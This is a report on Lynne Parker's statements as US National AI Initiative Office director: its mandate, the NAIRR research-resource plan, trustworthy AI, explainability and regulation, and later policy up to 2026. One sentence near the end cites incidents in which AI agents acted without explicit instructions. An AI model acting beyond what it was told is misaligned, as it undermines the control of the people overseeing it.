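# Lynne Parker's public statements on US AI strategy as director of the National AI Initiative Office, 2021–2022

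## What was the National AI Initiative Office, and what did Parker say it was for?

The National AI Initiative Office was the White House office that Congress created to coordinate the US government's work on artificial intelligence. The first Trump administration launched it in its last days, in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it. It sat within the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist known for her research on teams of robots, was its founding director and stayed until August 2022. Congress gave her office no power to regulate companies or give orders to other agencies, so the Associated Press (AP) overstated the job when it called her America's first AI czar. She could connect people and explain in public what the government was trying to do with AI.

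Parker grew up in Tennessee and earned her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For her 1994 dissertation, she borrowed three small wheeled rovers from iRobot to test Alliance, software meant to help robots learn from one another and cooperate on a mission, according to an AP profile carried by The Republic. She worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and then taught for more than twenty years at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. She entered federal service in 2015, spending two years as head of the information and intelligent systems division at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic computing research. She joined OSTP in August 2018 and became deputy US chief technology officer in November 2019. The university lent her to OSTP for all four of her years there, according to FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director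 Lynne Parker*.

### The law behind the office

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act set up the National AI Initiative, a ten-year federal programme with four purposes. The first two were to keep the United States ahead in AI research and development, and to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI in government and business. The other two were to prepare the workforce for AI across the economy, and to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies so that each would inform the others' work.

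The duties of the office's director, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* section lists, were modest. The director had to:

- give technical and administrative support to two committees, one of federal agencies and one of outside advisers;
- serve as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others;
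- hold regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organisations;
- promote agencies' access to the technologies, practices and expertise that came out of the Initiative.

The interagency committee was responsible for coordination. The head of OSTP co-chaired it with an official from the Commerce Department, the NSF or the Energy Department, which rotated yearly. The director's listed duties did not include dividing up budgets or settling disputes between agencies, and the head of OSTP was responsible even for the annual estimate of the office's costs. Congress also barred anyone associated with the Initiative from directing intelligence activities, so coordination with the intelligence agencies was limited to exchanging information.

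### Where Parker spoke about it

Nine public statements make up the known record of her time as director:

- In June 2021 she gave the AP interview, soon after President Biden's science adviser had taken office.
- In September 2021 she presented slides to the HPC User Forum, a meeting series on high-performance computing, with Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF. The slides are Parker and Gianchandani's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*.
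- On 17 September 2021 she gave an online talk on the same task force, which was planning a shared national infrastructure of computing power and data for researchers. The host's event page is the Congressional Internet Caucus Advisory Committee's *Dr. Lynne Parker On The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021).
- In November 2021 she closed the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in Boston, which Reilly (2021) covered in *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*.
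- In February 2022 Parker and Richardson published a post on OSTP's website that asked for comments on the government's AI research plan. Rashida Richardson was an OSTP adviser on data and democracy.
- On 25 May 2022 she announced the task force's interim report in a second OSTP post, *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Parker, 2022).
- In June 2022 she discussed the task force with Manish Parashar of the NSF at a virtual event, GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Gov* (2022). The listing in GovEvents' *AI Gov Series* (2022) gives the date as 16 June.
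- In August 2022 she gave an exit interview to Federal News Network.
- She spoke to MIT Technology Review on leaving as well. A notice by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes that conversation as covering the future of AI regulation.

Four of the nine concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the infrastructure that the task force was planning, so the record covers research access more fully than any other subject. None of the nine was testimony to Congress, and Parker is not known to have testified while she was director. She testified at a Senate hearing in May 2023, nine months after she had left.

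Parker and Gianchandani dated the National AI Initiative Act to 1 January 2020, a year too early. Reilly wrote that Parker became director under the Biden administration, but she took the post while Trump was still president.

### A hub with six lines of work

In the slides, Parker and Gianchandani called the office the "central hub" for federal coordination in AI research, development and demonstration, and for dealings with companies, universities and others. They also wrote that it was charged with "overseeing and implementing" the Initiative. This goes further than the statute, because an overseer can order others to stop and Congress had asked only for a hub. In the February 2022 post, Parker and Richardson wrote more carefully that the office "helps coordinate" federal AI activities.

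The slides divide the Initiative into six lines of work, arranged around the goal of US leadership in AI:

1. Give priority to AI research and development, to sustain the country's research leadership and capacity.
2. Strengthen the research infrastructure, by widening access to data, models and computing.
3. Advance trustworthy AI, by modernising governance and technical standards while protecting privacy, civil rights and other democratic values.
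4. Train a workforce ready for AI, from school and college to the retraining of adults.
5. Work with like-minded allies abroad.
6. Use AI in government itself, both in public services and in national security.

Two months later, at the Fortune conference, Parker gave the Initiative three goals: research, world leadership in trustworthy AI, and education for the jobs that AI would change. These match the first three purposes of the Act, in the same order. The fourth, coordination, is missing from her list as Reilly reported it, although her own slides had included it and it was the purpose closest to her office's daily work. She may have thought that a business audience had little interest in how civilian agencies share research with the Pentagon. Readers of the report would have learned the Initiative's goals but little about what her office did.

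Reilly's account would also have confused readers about the office's committees. Reilly wrote that Parker's office was forming a national AI advisory committee of academics and business people to "democratize access" to computing and data for research. That was the purpose of the NAIRR Task Force, which had existed since June 2021. Parker co-chaired the task force, which had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

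The National AI Advisory Committee was still being formed that November, and the office was reviewing nominations for it, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*. Congress wanted the committee to advise the president and the office on US competitiveness, the state of AI science, the workforce, accountability and legal rights, and whether the Initiative was dealing adequately with ethics, safety and security. The committee was also to judge how well the Initiative was managed and coordinated, so it would partly be reviewing Parker's own work. Parker and Alondra Nelson of OSTP represented the White House at the committee's launch, as a member recalled in a 2023 event transcript from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

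### What coordination meant in practice

The Select Committee on AI was the committee of agencies that the Act called for. It was part of the council through which the White House coordinates science policy across departments, and the office gave it technical and administrative support. Their most visible product was a plan for research spending, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan.

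Before the office existed, Parker co-led the first edition of the plan in 2016, under President Obama, and helped update it in 2019, under Trump. Congress then required a new edition for 2022, and in February of that year Parker and Richardson invited the public to comment on its goals, priorities and metrics. They received more than 60 responses, most of which touched on the ethical and social effects of AI or on its safety and security. When Parker left in August, Federal News Network reported that the update would appear at the end of the year.

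The National Science and Technology Council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023, about five months late. The Council kept the eight existing strategies, which run from long-term basic research to public-private partnerships, and added a ninth on international collaboration. It left regulation and governance to other federal documents. Agencies could therefore use the plan to decide which research to fund, but not which AI systems to buy or how to check them.

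The National AI Research Institutes are an example of coordination backed by funding. The programme dates from October 2019, more than a year before the Act, and Congress then wrote support for a network of such institutes into the Initiative. The NSF and its partners funded seven institutes in 2020 and eleven more in 2021, each with about $20 million over five years. The two rounds came to $140 million and $220 million, according to NSF's *Expanding the geography of innovation* (2021), for the total of $360 million that Federal News Network reported when Parker left.

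Each institute was meant to be a national centre for one subject, with partners from several sectors. The University of Oklahoma, for example, led one on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. It worked with seven other research institutions, Google, IBM, Nvidia, federal storm and hurricane forecasters, and state agencies in New York and Texas. Four of the eighteen institutes were in the Agriculture Department's part of the programme and worked on farming and food. Parker told Federal News Network that the institutes helped the country compete because they brought together experts and students from many disciplines. The institutes are good evidence that agencies could pool money and people around AI research, but weaker evidence that her office was important, since the NSF led the programme and had started it before the office existed.

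### Were agencies acting, and was AI policy nonpartisan?

"Agencies are acting on these reports," Parker said in the same exit interview. She said they had built up their capacity and thought hard about how to use AI responsibly. The article noted that AI.gov, the Initiative's website, listed more than 20 strategy documents. This partly supports her claim, since agencies were certainly writing strategies, but it doesn't show whether they were carrying them out. Her own later testimony was less positive on that point.

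At the Fortune conference, Parker also said that AI was not a partisan issue and that most AI legislation passed with support from both parties and in both chambers. She described a spectrum from people worried about harmful uses of AI to people worried about losing innovation, but she thought politicians of every kind saw the need to balance these concerns.

The history of Parker's office supports her on this point. Congress created it with votes from both parties, Trump launched it, and Biden kept both the office and its director. The tone changed more than the structure did. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab told the AP in 2021 that Biden's version of AI.gov presented AI as a global project to improve humanity, whereas the Trump administration had talked of a race to win.

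Her claim has held up less well on which harms the government should care about. In July 2025 the second Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged federal standards officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from their guidance on AI risk. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing, lists that recommendation alongside others that either party could have written, such as more computing power for researchers. The agreement Parker described was on research funding and largely lasted, but agreement on what responsible AI means did not.

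### The gap she described after leaving

On 16 May 2023 Parker, by then back at the University of Tennessee, testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs about the government's own use of AI. In *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, Parker (2023) named the two bodies that Congress had created in this area: her former office, and a centre at the General Services Administration that helps agencies adopt AI. She said neither had the role of leading and coordinating agencies in their "practical governance and use of AI", and that a lack of overarching guidance was slowing responsible adoption. A law and a presidential order, both from 2020, had directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and performance, to write such guidance, but in May 2023 it was still planning a draft.

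This is partly consistent with the "central hub" of 2021. Parker and Gianchandani had used the phrase about research, development and demonstration, where it holds up reasonably well, since the office supported the committee, sought comments on the plan and answered for the Initiative in public. But the same slides had listed the use of AI in government among the six lines of work, and nobody was in charge of that. In August 2022, as director, Parker described agencies that were building capacity and thinking carefully. As a witness she could point to some progress, since twenty departments and agencies had by then catalogued their uses of AI, but she described a government held back by missing guidance and leadership. Her change of role probably explains some of the difference.

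As a remedy, Parker proposed that Congress direct every agency to hire a chief AI officer, who would keep the agency's AI strategy up to date and coordinate how it designed, bought and used AI. These officers would sit on a council that OMB and her old office would lead together. OMB would bring its authority over procurement, finance and information technology, and the office would bring its expertise and its contacts across the agencies and outside government. The plan would have given the office a share in the kind of authority it had lacked under her. The council would write guidance, help agencies apply it, and search the catalogues for dozens of common processes that AI could transform.

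The office was not ready to take that on because nobody had replaced Parker as director since August 2022. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked her about the vacancy at the hearing, Parker said that having a director in place was imperative, according to Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan*.

Much of the remedy she proposed was adopted anyway, under presidents of both parties. This is some of the best support for her view that AI policy could cross party lines. Biden's 2023 executive order led to the first requirement that agencies appoint chief AI officers. Trump's administration kept the officers, and in April 2025 it told the OMB director to set up a council of them within 90 days, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* reported.

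The office had become less prominent by January 2026, when the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee was preparing to renew the Act and its briefing named OSTP rather than the office as the Initiative's coordinator. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal effort on AI, and Clayton's new "Super Intelligence Force" reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

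## Why did Parker want to widen access to AI research?

Parker thought that too few people had the computing power and data for frontier AI research, and that AI would be less fair and less inventive as a result. She called this gap the "resource divide". Her fullest account of it is the OSTP post of May 2022, in which she announced the interim report of the NAIRR Task Force. Parker argued in five steps:

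1. Progress at the frontier of AI often depends on large amounts of computing power and data.
2. Access to both is too often limited to large technology companies and rich universities.
3. Fewer people therefore take part in AI research, and fewer ideas and perspectives shape it.
4. The resulting systems may perpetuate biases and other inequalities.
5. The country also fails to build a research community that draws on all its talent.

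Parker acknowledged that the field was booming, with AI courses among the most popular at American universities, people founding AI companies quickly, and papers and patent applications still rising. But she said this growth hid how hard it still was to enter the field.

### Which steps had evidence behind them?

Parker's post has no figures or citations for any of the five steps. The evidence is in the report she was announcing, the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022*, which has about a hundred notes.

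The notes support the first two steps best. The task force wrote that only the very largest private firms could still take part in some subfields, citing a 2021 Stanford white paper. It cited the final report of the National Security Commission on AI and research on the "compute divide" as evidence that resources were concentrated. The white paper was not independent of the task force, because it came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), whose co-director, Fei-Fei Li, was a task force member.

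The task force relied on doctorate figures to show who takes part in AI research. Of the US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2020, about 51 per cent were white, 30 per cent Asian, 7 per cent Hispanic and 2 per cent Black. The exact percentages fit a group of only 116 graduates, two of them Black. They show that the field was narrow, but not that a shortage of computing made it narrow. Women earned about 20 per cent of AI doctorates in North America, about the same as their share of computer science doctorates as a whole. If a lack of computing power were the main thing keeping women out, their share should have been lower in AI.

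The fourth step is even weaker. The works that the task force cited are good evidence that biased AI systems exist, but they give less support to the claim that a more varied group of researchers would have avoided building them. That claim is plausible, since people tend to notice the failures that affect them, but Parker only asserted it.

The task force's evidence of lost talent was a "brain drain" from universities to a small set of large corporations and a drop in new AI doctorates among people based in the US. The brain drain makes it harder for universities to train the next generation, but it is not a loss to the country in the same sense, because a professor can leave for Google without leaving the United States. Parker's claims about who had the computers and data were much better supported than her claims about what would change if more people had them.

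### What would the NAIRR contain?

The NAIRR was to be a federation. Universities, national laboratories, agencies and companies would go on running their own machines and data collections, and researchers would reach them through one shared portal. The portal would offer:

- computing power, from ordinary servers to supercomputers and commercial cloud services;
- data from government and private sources;
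- testbeds, which are real or simulated environments for trying out AI systems, such as a robotics laboratory;
- training materials and technical support.

The task force expected tens of thousands of users. Most would be researchers and students at American universities, non-profit organisations and federal agencies, along with small companies that held federal research grants. Other companies could have limited access for research in the public interest, provided they published the results.

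Parker set out four aims for the NAIRR at the June 2022 event, as reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *National Initiative Aims to Democratize AI Research Access* (2022). The interim report explains what each one meant:

1. Spur innovation, by supporting new methods in both basic and applied AI research.
2. Increase the diversity of talent, by lowering the barriers to research whatever a person's background, institution or region.
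3. Improve capacity, so that a growing number of researchers can work with the best current tools.
4. Advance trustworthy AI, by offering information, tools and training for research on it.

To support the fourth aim, the task force proposed requiring users to complete training on privacy and civil rights every year and having reviewers check projects for ethical problems. It also wanted a collection of deliberately biased data sets, so that researchers could test how models performed on them.

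These aims compete when computing time is scarce. At its October 2021 meeting, the task force agreed to provide both high-end machines for very large AI problems and enough capacity for many users at once, according to the White House. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), calls for at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). It also calls for starter grants worth about $1,000 in computing time, enough for a class of students for a semester, and says applicants would get an answer in under two weeks. A single large training run could use as much computing time as a great many such classes. The task force left the exact mix of machines to future funding competitions.

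### Who planned it?

Parker and her NSF co-chair held two of the task force's four government seats, and officials from an Energy Department laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the other two. The academics came from Stanford, New York University, the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin. The private members were the heads of the data company Defined.ai and the Allen Institute for AI, a former IBM engineer, and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud.

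The task force was worried about a resource divide, but its own members were on the well-resourced side. None of its four academics came from a small regional university or a historically Black one. The task force partly made up for this with its guest speakers, who included people from the historically Black institutions Alabama A&M, Jackson State, Morehouse and Florida A&M.

By the time of the interim report, the task force had held seven public meetings, heard from 39 outside experts and considered 84 responses from the public. The first meeting looked at how the National Institutes of Health connects its researchers with commercial cloud services. Later meetings covered governance, data, privacy and civil rights, user needs, and ethical review, and at the seventh the members voted on the report. In their September 2021 slides, Parker and Gianchandani listed the questions they had put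 to the public. They invited criticism of the central idea by including a question about where the NAIRR might fail to democratise access and how to fix that.

### From fairness to American leadership

Parker's May 2022 post discusses fairness, diversity and AI that works for all Americans, but does not mention US leadership in AI. In her exit interview with Federal News Network that August, she focused on leadership, saying that the country had to enable its "full and diverse talent" to contribute in order to sustain it. She had probably not changed her mind, since the director of the NSF and Alondra Nelson of OSTP had used almost the same sentence in May, in the letter at the front of the interim report.

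This version of the argument is easier to defend because it requires only that some able people lack the means to do AI research, and doesn't depend on any claim about bias. But the companies with the most resources were also a large part of the reason the United States led in 2022. Wider access might help through later generations of researchers, but it could do little for the country's position that year.

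Parker also said in the interview that the national laboratories had plenty of computing power. The government already funds those laboratories, so it could in principle share their computing power before buying more. But the task force had found that many existing research machines were running at or near capacity.

### Could technology companies capture researchers' data?

One objection to the NAIRR was that technology companies would supply much of the computing and could capture the data of the researchers who used it. Google Cloud had a seat on the NAIRR task force, and Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle all answered the task force's 2021 request for comments. Outside providers would own most of the NAIRR's resources, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023).

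The NAIRR Task Force did propose safeguards. It wanted standard legal agreements under which users would keep the intellectual property they developed, but a supplier can learn a lot from data it doesn't own. For cloud services, it recommended the security standards that federal agencies already use, together with "zero trust" design, in which no person or machine is trusted by default, even inside the system's own network. These measures protect better against intruders than against the company that runs the machines.

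The NAIRR Task Force also adopted the Five Safes, a British framework for vetting research on sensitive data. It covers the project, the people, the data, the work setting and the results researchers take away. This mainly protects the people described in the data from careless or dishonest researchers, which is a different problem from suppliers misusing users' data. The task force's final report added common contract terms for all suppliers and a separate secure zone for legally protected data. The contracts would be the natural place to forbid suppliers to inspect users' data or train their own models on it, but the security rules in the two reports do not spell out such a ban.

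So the reports support the claims that researchers would own their work and that outsiders would find it hard to steal, but not the claim that suppliers would be unable to look at it. Companies could read some of the information anyway, since the task force wanted a public register of each project's data, questions and methods.

### Other objections

Dependence on the cloud companies was a broader worry. In a joint response in 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study the social effects of technology, argued that building the NAIRR on commercial infrastructure would entrench the large companies it was supposed to counterbalance. The task force noted in its interim report that moving large data sets can be expensive on commercial clouds. That expense would contribute to the entrenchment by giving laboratories a reason to stay with the company that already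 stores their data.

In response, the task force proposed mixing commercial and publicly funded machines, holding new competitions among suppliers every two years, and specifying a standard software environment that would run on all the machines. This would make it easier to switch suppliers, but it would not address the deeper complaint that public money for AI research would flow to the same few firms.

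OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) contains the second round of comments, which addressed the interim report. The agencies counted 23 responses, far fewer than in the first round. The App Association, which represents small software companies, broadly supported the plan but wanted clearer rules on who would be liable when AI caused harm.

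Stanford HAI agreed with most of the plan, which it said aligned very closely with its own white paper. But its *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022) proposed limiting access to researchers at American universities and colleges for the first three years of a pilot. This would have made the project easier to manage, but the task force wanted to include small companies and non-profits and kept them in.

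### What became of the plan?

The task force published its final report in January 2023, five months after Parker left, and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million. Running the NAIRR would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year. Federal News Network reported that the NAIRR could begin operating within 21 months if it received enough money.

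Most of the task force wanted the NSF to house the NAIRR and an independent organisation to run it day to day. The director of Parker's old office, a post that was vacant at the time, would chair the committee of agencies that set the NAIRR's direction.

The NAIRR's budget of about $430 million a year was large for academic computing, but private investment in AI had reached roughly $93.5 billion in 2021, according to the task force. The NAIRR could have done a lot for universities that had almost nothing, but it could not have brought them level with the largest companies. It would therefore have narrowed the gap among universities more than the gap between universities and industry.

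The task force had also suggested a pilot to get some resources to researchers while the full system was being built, and this part went ahead. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the NSF to start the pilot, which opened in January 2024 using federal supercomputers and contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Members of both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, in July 2023. That Congress ended without passing it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

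The second Trump administration kept the NAIRR. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean and lasting organisation to run it, and the NSF invited proposals for an operations centre that year. When the plan came out, the NAIRR was still a pilot, without the law or the budget that the task force had asked for.

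## What did Parker mean by trustworthy AI, and what regulation did she favour?

Parker used "trustworthy AI" to mean systems that people have good reason to rely on because they treat people fairly, protect privacy and civil rights, and can explain their decisions when the stakes are high. She thought riskier uses needed stricter rules, but she was less clear about who should write them. Between 2020 and 2022, she spoke against blanket regulation, praised Europe's comprehensive law and then called on individual agencies to regulate.

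### The harms she named

Parker's main worry was that AI would make unfair decisions about people's lives. In June 2021 she told the AP that the government had to make sure AI did not disadvantage certain people or produce "biased outcomes". She also wanted people to learn what AI tools can do, so that they "don't treat it as magic". WNKY headlined its version of the story *Biden’s AI czar focuses on societal risks, preventing harm*. But the AP presented these concerns as the new administration's priorities, to which Parker was adapting. It reported that some people who had worked with her were unsure how much of a shift this was for her.

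Parker gave her fullest account of the harms in the February 2022 post, where she and Richardson wrote that AI can improve decisions but too often "compounds historical patterns of bias and deepens existing inequality". They blamed biased data and biased design. They gave no examples of harmful systems, but tenant-screening software illustrates both problems. If a developer trains the software on the decisions of landlords who turned away people from certain neighbourhoods, it will learn to reject people from those neighbourhoods too. The developer could also design it badly, for instance by counting every eviction notice against an applicant, even those a court threw out.

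Richardson had previously studied how biased police records distort crime-prediction software, so some of the post's sharper language may be hers. But Parker had raised the issue of biased outcomes with the AP on her own eight months earlier.

### What she did not mention

When cybersecurity came up at the Fortune conference, Parker talked about deliberate misuse. She said that many technologies could be used for both good and bad ends, and that AI needed the right rules and governance. In her known statements as director, she did not raise the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems.

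Her silence on loss of control is weak evidence of what she thought. Journalists chose most of the questions and quotations, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until three months after she left. The federal research plan had a strategy on the safety and security of AI. Federal News Network listed it among the government's priorities in her exit interview, and she said there had been good progress on all of them. The 2016 edition of the plan, which she co-led, discussed software that might one day rewrite and improve itself, and called for research on keeping such systems safe. So she knew about the problem, but in public she talked about harms that were already happening.

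### When should an AI system explain itself?

At the Fortune conference in November 2021, Parker said it was hard to trust a system without knowing how it reached its decisions. She wanted to know if it relied on "some crazy reasoning". But she thought a system might not need a deep explanation if it worked well and put nobody's life or civil rights at risk.

She compared such systems to medicines, saying that nobody fully understands how all drugs work, but "empirically, they work". This is a fair point, since people can reasonably rely on something without knowing its mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

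But people trust drugs because of a system of testing that most AI lacked. A company generally has to show in controlled trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, and it must report serious side effects afterwards. Nobody had to do the same for tenant-screening software in 2021. An approved drug also stays the same, whereas a developer can update an AI system overnight. Even without an update, software that worked on last year's applicants may do worse on this year's.

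The comparison is weakest for decisions about a person's rights. A trial shows how well a drug works across a group of patients, which is useful to someone deciding whether to take it. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the decision was right in their own case, and they can't learn that from the software's average accuracy. US law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons. Parker allowed for this problem by leaving civil rights cases out of her exception.

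The comparison also supports a broader conclusion than she drew. General anaesthetics are not low-risk, but doctors use them without fully understanding them because the evidence that they work is so strong. By the same logic, strong evidence could justify using an unexplained AI system to read cancer scans, even though lives depend on it. How much explanation a system needs would then depend on the risk, the evidence for the system, and whether anyone is owed reasons.

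Parker also said that in many applications people had to choose between a very accurate system they didn't fully understand and a clearer one that performed less well. She hoped research would remove this trade-off. It was real for tasks such as recognising images and speech, but often much smaller for predictions from a short list of facts about a person, such as income or past convictions, where simple models can do about as well as complex ones. Decisions on loans and sentencing often rely on such predictions, so people may not have had to give up much accuracy to get an explanation in some of the cases where bias does most harm.

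### Can regulation help innovation?

Parker told the same audience that "the right regulation can actually spur innovation". She argued that people will not use technologies they don't trust, and that rules can provide some of that trust. She said a patchwork of regulatory approaches was "not helping innovation at all". She did not explain why, but a company that sells in several places has to meet each set of rules, and small companies are least able to afford the lawyers.

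Parker's argument works well when the people who need to trust a system are also the ones buying it. A hospital might put off buying diagnostic software until a regulator has set a standard for it, and a good standard would then help the developer. The argument works less well for housing, because a landlord may trust and buy software that is unfair to tenants. Rules to protect the tenants could then reduce sales, though they might still be worth having for the sake of fairness rather than innovation. Parker's claim depends heavily on what makes a regulation the "right" one, which she did not explain.

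### Did she want to copy Europe's law?

Parker called the EU AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". Her words were more cautious than the headline on Reilly's article, which said that the United States "should model" Europe's approach to regulation.

Reilly also wrote that Parker thought a vision similar to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was "a must", but did not quote her saying anything that strong. The engineering society ASME then told its members that she had shared how the United States could follow the EU's approach. Anyone who read only the headline or the ASME summary would have thought the White House had a more definite policy than Parker had described.

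The EU AI Act was also only a proposal at the time. The European Commission had published it earlier in 2021, and it sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk. EU lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). We can therefore infer from Parker's praise that she liked the idea of grading rules by risk, but not what she would have thought of the final law.

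Still, the White House's tone had changed markedly since January 2020, when Trump was president and OSTP urged Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models".

### How did her position change?

Parker was deputy chief technology officer in January 2020, when the Trump administration released draft principles for agencies that might regulate companies' use of AI. "We purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations," she said (AP, quoted in Governing 2020). She and Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, also briefed reporters on the principles. The harshest remarks in VentureBeat's report came from others. OSTP warned Europe in a statement, and an unnamed official called local bans on facial recognition examples of overregulation.

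The ten principles were less hostile to regulation than those remarks. They included public trust, public participation and non-discrimination, and left agencies to write rules case by case, since drones and medical devices need different rules. But they contained no position on facial recognition, deepfakes or automated decisions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) noted. The administration issued the final guidance that November. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and sensible in scope, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

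In June 2021, Parker told the AP that she was looking closely at Europe's efforts to limit risky uses of AI. In November, she praised the EU proposal.

In October 2022, two months after leaving, she said at an event that agencies should consider what regulation was needed for the uses of AI in their own fields, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. An overarching approach that tried "to treat all AI the same" would not work, she said. She had said something similar in January 2020 when explaining why the government should avoid broad rules, but her emphasis in 2022 was on getting regulators more involved.

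### Do these positions fit together?

On risk, Parker's admiration for the EU proposal was mostly compatible with her opposition to one-size-fits-all regulation. She consistently thought that different uses of AI need different treatment, and the proposal set stricter rules for riskier uses.

They fit together less well on who should regulate. The EU chose one law for many sectors, whereas Parker's proposal of October 2022 would have left each American agency to decide for its own sector. That could produce the patchwork she had criticised eleven months earlier. She may have meant a patchwork of national laws, since she then said that countries needed to work on this together. That would lessen the contradiction, but companies would still have to deal with several American regulators.

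Most of her statements can be reconciled if she favoured a common method for assessing risk, with stricter rules from each agency where needed. She came close to proposing this in May 2023, when she testified that Congress should require agencies to use the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from NIST, and that agencies' riskier uses of AI needed further governance. But her testimony concerned the government's own AI, so it was not a full plan for regulating companies.

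Regulating by sector also leaves gaps where no agency has authority. Most criminal sentencing takes place in state courts, which federal agencies do not regulate, so Parker's approach would have done little about biased software there. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* found clear but uneven progress on sector-by-sector regulation under Biden, including in financial services, health care and hiring, and said the administration had missed some early opportunities.

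Parker and Richardson had mentioned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in February 2022, when OSTP was still calling for it to be developed. OSTP published it that October, just before Parker spoke. It set out principles on safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative, but it was not law. Parker admitted that it "doesn't have any teeth". She still expected a "ripple effect", because the White House could influence companies and agencies by recommending good practice.

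Some of the same ideas later became requirements. In 2024 OMB told agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems, be open about them and add safeguards for high-impact uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is consistent with a ripple effect but not strong evidence of one, because by then Biden had issued an executive order on AI that agencies had to follow.

### How does the NIST framework work?

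Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in the same Act that created Parker's office, and NIST released it in January 2023. It asks organisations to do four kinds of work, which it calls Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A housing agency that wanted software to rank applicants for subsidised flats might use them like this:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for the software, which laws apply and who can switch it off.
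- Map: write down what the software is for, whom it will affect and how it could harm them.
- Measure: test it, for example by checking whether it wrongly ranks disabled applicants lower than others.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most, then fix the software, add human review or abandon it.

The agency would repeat this work as the software and the applicants changed. The method fits Parker's view that a chatbot for routine questions needs less oversight than a system that decides who gets a home. It also fits the risk-based approach to AI policy that she recommended in an October 2022 talk with Kratsios, who was by then at the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *The Future of AI in America* (2022) says she cited the "NIST National AI Initiative Act" as a model. No law has that name, so she probably meant NIST's work under the National AI Initiative Act.

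The framework's main weakness is that it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The housing agency could find that its software was unfair, record the problem and still use the software. Because the framework is voluntary, the agency could also ignore it, unless a law or order required its use.

### Where do the rules stand in late 2026?

The NIST framework is still in use. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, still used the original version in November 2026, matching its 72 items to a set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. People have also applied the framework to risks Parker did not discuss. After incidents in which AI agents acted without explicit instructions, Chen (2026), in *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*, recommended that developers use it to catch the risks of frontier models before release.

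Its account of harm has become more contentious because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for cutting its references to misinformation and other contested subjects. Parker was back at OSTP as principal deputy director at the time, though she is not known to have contributed to that recommendation. She left soon after the plan came out, according to MeriTalk.

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Its bans on the most dangerous practices took effect in February 2025, and most of its other rules in August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which matter most for the kinds of decision that worried Parker. Those rules will apply from December 2027 for one group of uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

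The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the standards can presume that they comply with the law, but European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the 2026 amendments that postponed the rules also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thought the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

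The delay complicates Parker's argument that regulation can help innovation by creating trust. With a single law, companies avoided having to follow 27 national ones, but for years they could not be sure how to comply with its strictest rules.

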